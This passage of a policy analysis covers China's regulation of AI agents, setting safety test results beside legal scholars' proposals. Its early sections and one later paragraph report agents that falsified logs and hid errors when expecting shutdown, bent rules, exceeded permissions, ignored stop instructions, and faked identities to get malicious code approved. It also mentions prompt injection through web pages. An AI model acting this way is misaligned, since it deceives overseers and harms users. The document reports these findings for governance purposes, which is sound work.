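Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, one of the drafters of the planned mandatory standard, studied what they call "toxic proactivity". They gave agents tasks that could only be completed through a harmful act. Eight of 10 leading models committed the harmful act more than 65 percent of the time, according to AI Safety in China. Agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors, while others bent the rules for the person they served. Stronger reasoning ability did not lower the rates, and mainly replaced deception with open rule-breaking that the agent justified to itself.

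These percentages are higher than accident rates in ordinary use would be, because the test consisted entirely of forced choices between failure and wrongdoing, which most tasks don't involve. The test does show that developers cannot count on a model to refuse when it faces such a choice.

*Boiling the Frog*, a test by Bisconti and colleagues, is closer to ordinary office work. A simulated employee asks an agent to edit files in a sealed-off workspace, and some of the requests would leave a file in an unsafe state. The researchers ignore what the agent says and count a failure only if the file changes. Across nine models and 157 scenarios, agents failed 44.4 percent of the time. Failure rates ranged from 20.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite was above 80 percent.

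The surrounding software made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.3 failed only 3.8 percent of the time when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool, although it also completed less of the harmless work. Gemini remained highly vulnerable in OpenClaw. Testing a model alone therefore gives little information about the finished agent, and a useful pre-launch test would have to cover the whole product, including its permissions.

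Researchers at Tianjin University built a system called AIR that detects an agent's mistakes while the agent is running, contains the damage and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. AI Safety in China reports that AIR succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at each stage, across agents that write code, control robots or operate computers. The result suggests that a duty to contain errors would be feasible, although some errors, such as a payment to a stranger, are harder to reverse than a bad file edit.

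### From a failed test to a new duty

A bad test result supports a new rule only if existing duties don't cover the failure and the new rule would change what companies do. Many failures don't meet both conditions.

The 2023 Measures do not apply to an office agent that weakens its employer's approval rules, but the employer bears most of the loss and can deny the agent permission to edit the files that contain those rules. A new rule would add more where outsiders rely on the records, such as when an agent falsifies a safety training log that an inspector will read.

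Falsified logs are a stronger reason for dedicated rules. Companies have no general duty to record which component made each decision, and such a record would not help much if the agent could rewrite it. Developers have little reason to preserve evidence against themselves, so a duty to store action logs where the agent cannot alter them would probably change their conduct, and testing it would take few resources.

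The case for requiring confirmation before payment is harder to judge. Existing duties do not cover the failure, but whether a rule would change much depends on what developers already do, and the evidence on that is mixed. 浪潮不癫 notes that ByteDance suspended some automated operations on its first phone after the backlash. This suggests that pressure from banks and app owners can restrain a large company, but a small developer whose agent runs in a browser faces less of it. *Boiling the Frog* gave its agents only files to edit, and the dilemma tests were not designed to catch ordinary mistakes, so neither measures how often phone agents pay for the wrong flight.

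## What Chinese legal scholars and outside analysts argue

Even the experts who most trust China's existing rules accept that agents strain them. They disagree about how large the gap is, whether to close it now, and whether to use a CAC measure, a technical standard or a statute. These questions are separate, so someone who wants to postpone a national AI law may still want a rule on agents next year.

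### How large the gap is

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an October 2026 book, finds that China's regime reaches agents "not at all". It scores six regimes from 0 to 3 on eight layers of an AI system. A score of 0 means that no provision reaches the layer, 1 means indirect reach or voluntary guidance, and 3 means a specific, enforceable duty. China scores 3 on source data, models and outputs, 1 on actions and 0 on agents. The EU, India and the United States also score 0 on agents.

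The book's score of zero for China was out of date at publication. Voluntary guidance earns a one on the book's scale, and by October China had the May 2026 Opinions and a TC260 framework with an appendix devoted to agent risks. The China section stops at the previous framework, from September 2025, although the Europe section covers developments up to July 2026. The scoring is also inconsistent, because an American voluntary framework gets a one merely for mentioning agents, even though China's 2025 framework, which also mentions them, gets a zero.

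By contrast, the American law professor Larry Catá Backer counts the Opinions among thirteen instruments on agentic AI from around the world, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with many Chinese companies and institutes among its contributors, lists "responsible agent applications" among the subjects for which China is developing targeted rules. That overstates China's progress on agents, because the other subjects on the list, such as content labels, already have their own binding measures and agents do not.

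The book is more convincing on its "compliant-yet-ungoverned" test. A system fails the test if it complies with every rule that applies to it, but no rule sets a duty for the layer in question and harm can start there without the rules preventing or recording it. In China, an agent that runs in a browser and pays without asking still fails. The book also finds no general duty in the other regimes to authorise each action, so China is not unusually late. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, which describes the position in March 2026, notes that OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Code also launched without a binding standard for agents.

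The gap matters less if people can easily contain an agent. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts, whom it does not name, think American fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access or shut it down. Geopolitechs sums up the official approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

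Some evidence supports this account of Chinese opinion. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that one state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. But the newsletter has also covered an expert at a leading national security think tank who warned of humans losing control of AI.

The containment argument is largely right for everyday mistakes. A spending cap limits what a wrong flight can cost, however badly the agent reasons. But someone has to set the cap, and many people installed OpenClaw with broad permissions and weak default settings. Limits also need to be enforced outside the model. The World Internet Conference cites tests in simulated operating systems and databases in which some models exceeded their permissions or ignored a human instruction to stop. The argument therefore supports a rule requiring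 caps and enforced permissions, and China has no such rule for agents in general.

### Adapting the duties that companies already have

He Bo, who directs research on internet law at CAICT, argued in an August 2026 interview with the newspaper 时代周报 that China already has a basic legal framework for AI and that the main task is to make it work (*AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发*, 2026). He was responding to a disclosure days earlier by Britain's AI Security Institute that an agent had written malicious code during a test and created false online identities to get people to approve the code.

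The interview also covers problems that enforcement alone won't fix, including unclear civil responsibility and inconsistent standards in court. The top court can make judgments more consistent by publishing model cases, but these cannot replace action logs, which companies are not required to keep.

Zhao Jingwu (赵精武), an associate professor of law at Beihang University, would extend the existing duties much further. Regulators have usually put the main burden on developers and service providers because those companies have the most control. In Legal Daily on 4 December 2026, Zhao argued that this logic no longer works well for agents, because users grant permissions carelessly, some deliberately break the provider's restrictions, and outsiders can plant malicious text in the web pages an agent reads.

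Zhao would extend cybersecurity duties from network operators to developers, providers, deployers and users, according to how much control each had in the specific case. The duties would also cover more stages of a task, such as when an agent requests a permission or collects data from a website. Companies would have to explain in plain language what a permission does and the risks it carries. They would also keep logs and audit the agent's behaviour, which would make it easier to prove what went wrong.

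In the flight example, the phone maker would explain what screen access exposes before the user grants it. Its logs should show whether the wrong date came from the user, the model or the travel company's app.

Tying duties to control is sensible, and the World Internet Conference recommends a similar approach for models, interfaces and permissions. But under a case-by-case test, a company can know little about its duties in advance. Duties on users are also hard to justify when, as Zhao concedes, some users do not understand what they are authorising.

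The harder problem is the legal basis. Zhao relies on the AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law to help define everyone's duties. AI Safety in China noted that the clause adds no new legal requirements, though Legal 500 sees it as a basis for later AI rules. A court might well hold that a careful company keeps action logs, but a regulator would struggle to fine a company for lacking a log that no rule mentions. Somebody would therefore have to write the duty down, and adapting the existing duties would then look a lot like making a rule for agents.

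### Writing new rules for agents

Several prominent figures want China to move directly to dedicated legislation on agents. In *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭*, the legal scholar Ji Weidong (2026) called for timely legislation of this kind, arguing that preventing social risks from such a fast-moving technology requires new institutions.

Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the MIIT, made a more practical case at a security conference that Economic Daily covered in *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (赖奇春 and 黄鑫, 2026). Zhao said agents imitate people so well that security systems built on identity may stop working. It's also unclear how to treat an agent that signs a contract or exceeds its authority. The proposed remedy is certification suited to agents, graded control of high-risk ones, and a clear division of responsibility among developers, deployers and operators.

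Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, wants mechanisms for AI agents' identity, authorisation, records and control, according to *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (陈彬, 2026). Li would also judge an agent's risk by both what it can do and where it works. An office agent with access to money would then leave the lighter tier of the May 2026 Opinions, but one that only drafts meeting minutes would stay in it.

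The main objection is that the technology is still changing. Zhao Jingwu notes that the industry's technical approaches, business models and division of labour have not settled. A definition that fits the agents of 2026 could miss those of 2028 or cover harmless tools. If the boundary is unclear, companies may also withdraw products, as happened with chatbot characters in July. This is a good reason to define the rule by actions such as paying, deleting or sending, which will probably change less than the software.

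Verifying an agent's identity lets a bank see which agent is trying to log in, but not whether the customer approved the transfer. It also doesn't address the power of whoever runs the assistant. Toh, in *AI Agent regulation*, points out that an assistant through which people shop and book could favour its owner's services. Chinese lawyers are already discussing this under existing law. 张一川 (2026), in *智能体挑战个人信息保护 各方热议法律边界*, reports on a debate covering the Anti-Monopoly Law and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law as well as data protection.

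China's past practice suggests that a dedicated measure for agents is quite likely. Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, describes how regulators wrote separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and humanlike chatbots. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, defends this "small, fast and targeted" approach because it deals with concrete problems and leaves room for revision.

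But the older rules may be a poor template. Zhang Linghan explains that the deepfake rules require the service provider to manage both its technology suppliers and its users. Zhao Jingwu argues that no single company has that role when an agent works across several companies' systems. If a phone's agent books travel, for example, a CAC measure that copied the old structure would put most duties on the phone maker, which cannot see inside the travel company's booking system.

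### What the draft AI laws would do

Other scholars want a law for AI as a whole. In their introduction to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (杨建军, 张凌寒, 周辉 and colleagues, 2024), the editors of a Beihang University journal described faster AI legislation as the mainstream academic view, but noted that scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules. Three groups of scholars have published drafts of such a law, two of them before that introduction appeared. None has official status.

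The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published its model law in August 2023, before agents were common consumer products. The draft, translated by DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), relies mainly on a "negative list" of AI that requires a permit. A payment agent would need a permit only if regulators listed that type of system. An expert draft updated in 2025 added whistleblower protection, according to AI Safety in China. That could help an engineer who discovers that a company's agent rewrites its own logs.

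The China University of Political Science and Law draft, available in English from AGORA as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, requires developers, providers and users to prevent ethical risks. It covers using AI as well as providing it, so it would probably apply to a company that runs an agent only for its own staff, a use the 2023 Measures exempt. It would also apply to activities abroad that affect people in China, so in principle it could cover the foreign developer of OpenClaw.

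Scholars at Nanjing University released the newest draft on 9 April 2026. At 13 pages, it is less than half as long as the other two, according to AI Safety in China. It distinguishes deployers from developers, providers and users, which the 2023 Measures do not. Its high-risk class includes AI that affects life, safety or major property, and AI used in fields such as employment, finance and healthcare. A payroll agent could easily qualify as high-risk, but an agent that books holiday flights probably would not.

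These provisions would cover agents as one kind of AI among many. None of them specifies when an agent needs approval before making a payment. The Nanjing draft leaves such details to departmental rules because its lead author, Chen Kun, sees it as a basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. Even if the legislature passed the draft, the CAC would still have to write the rule on agents.

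A general law could still attach heavy penalties to the agent rule and settle how developers and deployers share liability, which a CAC measure cannot do. Li Shuguang wants a basic law soon, in addition to the mechanisms for agents. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (陈磊, 2026) that the law should focus on who decides which questions and by what procedure. That would be useful for agents, since the CAC and the MIIT are both writing requirements for them.

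### The case for waiting

In April 2026, state media carried two articles against a national AI law. According to AI Safety in China, one said the "conditions are not ripe" for unified legislation and the other called a systematic law "not advisable". The reasoning was that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, argues that China should legislate field by field and adopt a unified law when the time is right. Zhi says industries differ so much that one law for all of them would end up as vague principles. Meanwhile, lawmakers can learn what works from court cases and local experiments. In Zhi's view, they would be ready to write a unified law once they understood how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules perform.

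These conditions are weak because nobody can say when lawmakers have met them. AI may change faster than anyone can study it, in which case the right time to legislate would never come. Waiting for court cases is a particular problem with agents because people rarely sue over small losses. The Guangzhou injunction came about because a platform with money and lawyers had an interest in suing.

Zhi's argument against a general AI law is much weaker when applied to a rule on agents. Zhi favours legislating first where the need is urgent, and lists the boundaries of responsibility between developers, providers and users among the priorities for the next three to five years. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) likewise recommends "moving fast in small steps", and a short measure on agents would be one such step.

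*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, makes a more theoretical argument for restraint. It opposes early, strict and comprehensive regulation because such regulation treats AI as uniform. The essay traces many risks to a mismatch between an AI system's capability (能) and its judgement (智), and argues that the law should match both to the task. For example, a phone agent might be able to empty a bank account but misread dates. The remedy would be to limit its access to money until its judgement improves, so even this sceptical argument leads towards a narrow rule on permissions.

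Official plans partly support both sides. On 11 May 2026 the State Council announced that it would speed up comprehensive AI legislation. The legislature's plan, published the same day, only asks the relevant bodies to research and draft the legislation, with a review if circumstances allow. The State Council also wants better rules for major uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). These could include rules on agents, which could be issued before the general law.

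AI Safety in China summarises two earlier essays in which Zhang Linghan describes the legislative approach as evolving rather than stalling. Zhang, who led the drafting of one of the model laws, thinks AI requires updates to many existing statutes, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law. Updating existing statutes would also work for agents. For example, an amendment to the E-Commerce Law could specify who bears the cost when an agent buys the wrong ticket, which may be quicker than settling the question for all of AI.

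### A measure, a standard or a statute

Some of the disagreement about what form the rules should take comes from different uses of the word "legislation" (立法). Chinese commentators often apply it to departmental rules as well as statutes, and Zhi counts the rules on generative AI and deepfakes as part of China's legislative record. A CAC measure might therefore satisfy Ji Weidong's call for dedicated legislation on agents.

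The right type of rule depends on the problem it is meant to solve. Bisconti and colleagues expect the planned mandatory standard to give agent applications a binding security baseline. A standard works well for anything a laboratory can check, such as tamper-proof logs, but poorly for deciding who pays for a mistake. Within a year or so, a CAC measure could require confirmation before payment, though its penalties would be modest. Changing how liability is divided, or imposing heavy fines on companies for their internal agents, would need a statute. Zhi favours eventually moving filing and safety assessment into higher-ranking law too, to give them more authority.

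Guidance can also develop into binding rules. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind AI Safety in China, described TC260's long report on agents as a shift from ad hoc warnings towards more systematic governance. It did not call the guidance inadequate. It thought a basic security framework was the standard most likely to follow soon, and the planned mandatory standard fits that forecast. Concordia AI belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it is well informed about the committee but not entirely independent of it. He Bo's employer, CAICT, has a similar tie to the MIIT.

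Legal scholars are more reliable on what a legal text requires, because other lawyers can check their reading against the articles, than on how much a new duty would achieve. Neither Zhao Jingwu's article nor Zhang Linghan's has figures on how often agents cause losses or what it would cost to prevent them. Regulators could ask phone makers and payment companies for some of this data, such as the share of agent purchases that customers cancel or dispute, before deciding which payments need confirmation. Few governments collect this kind of information systematically. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.
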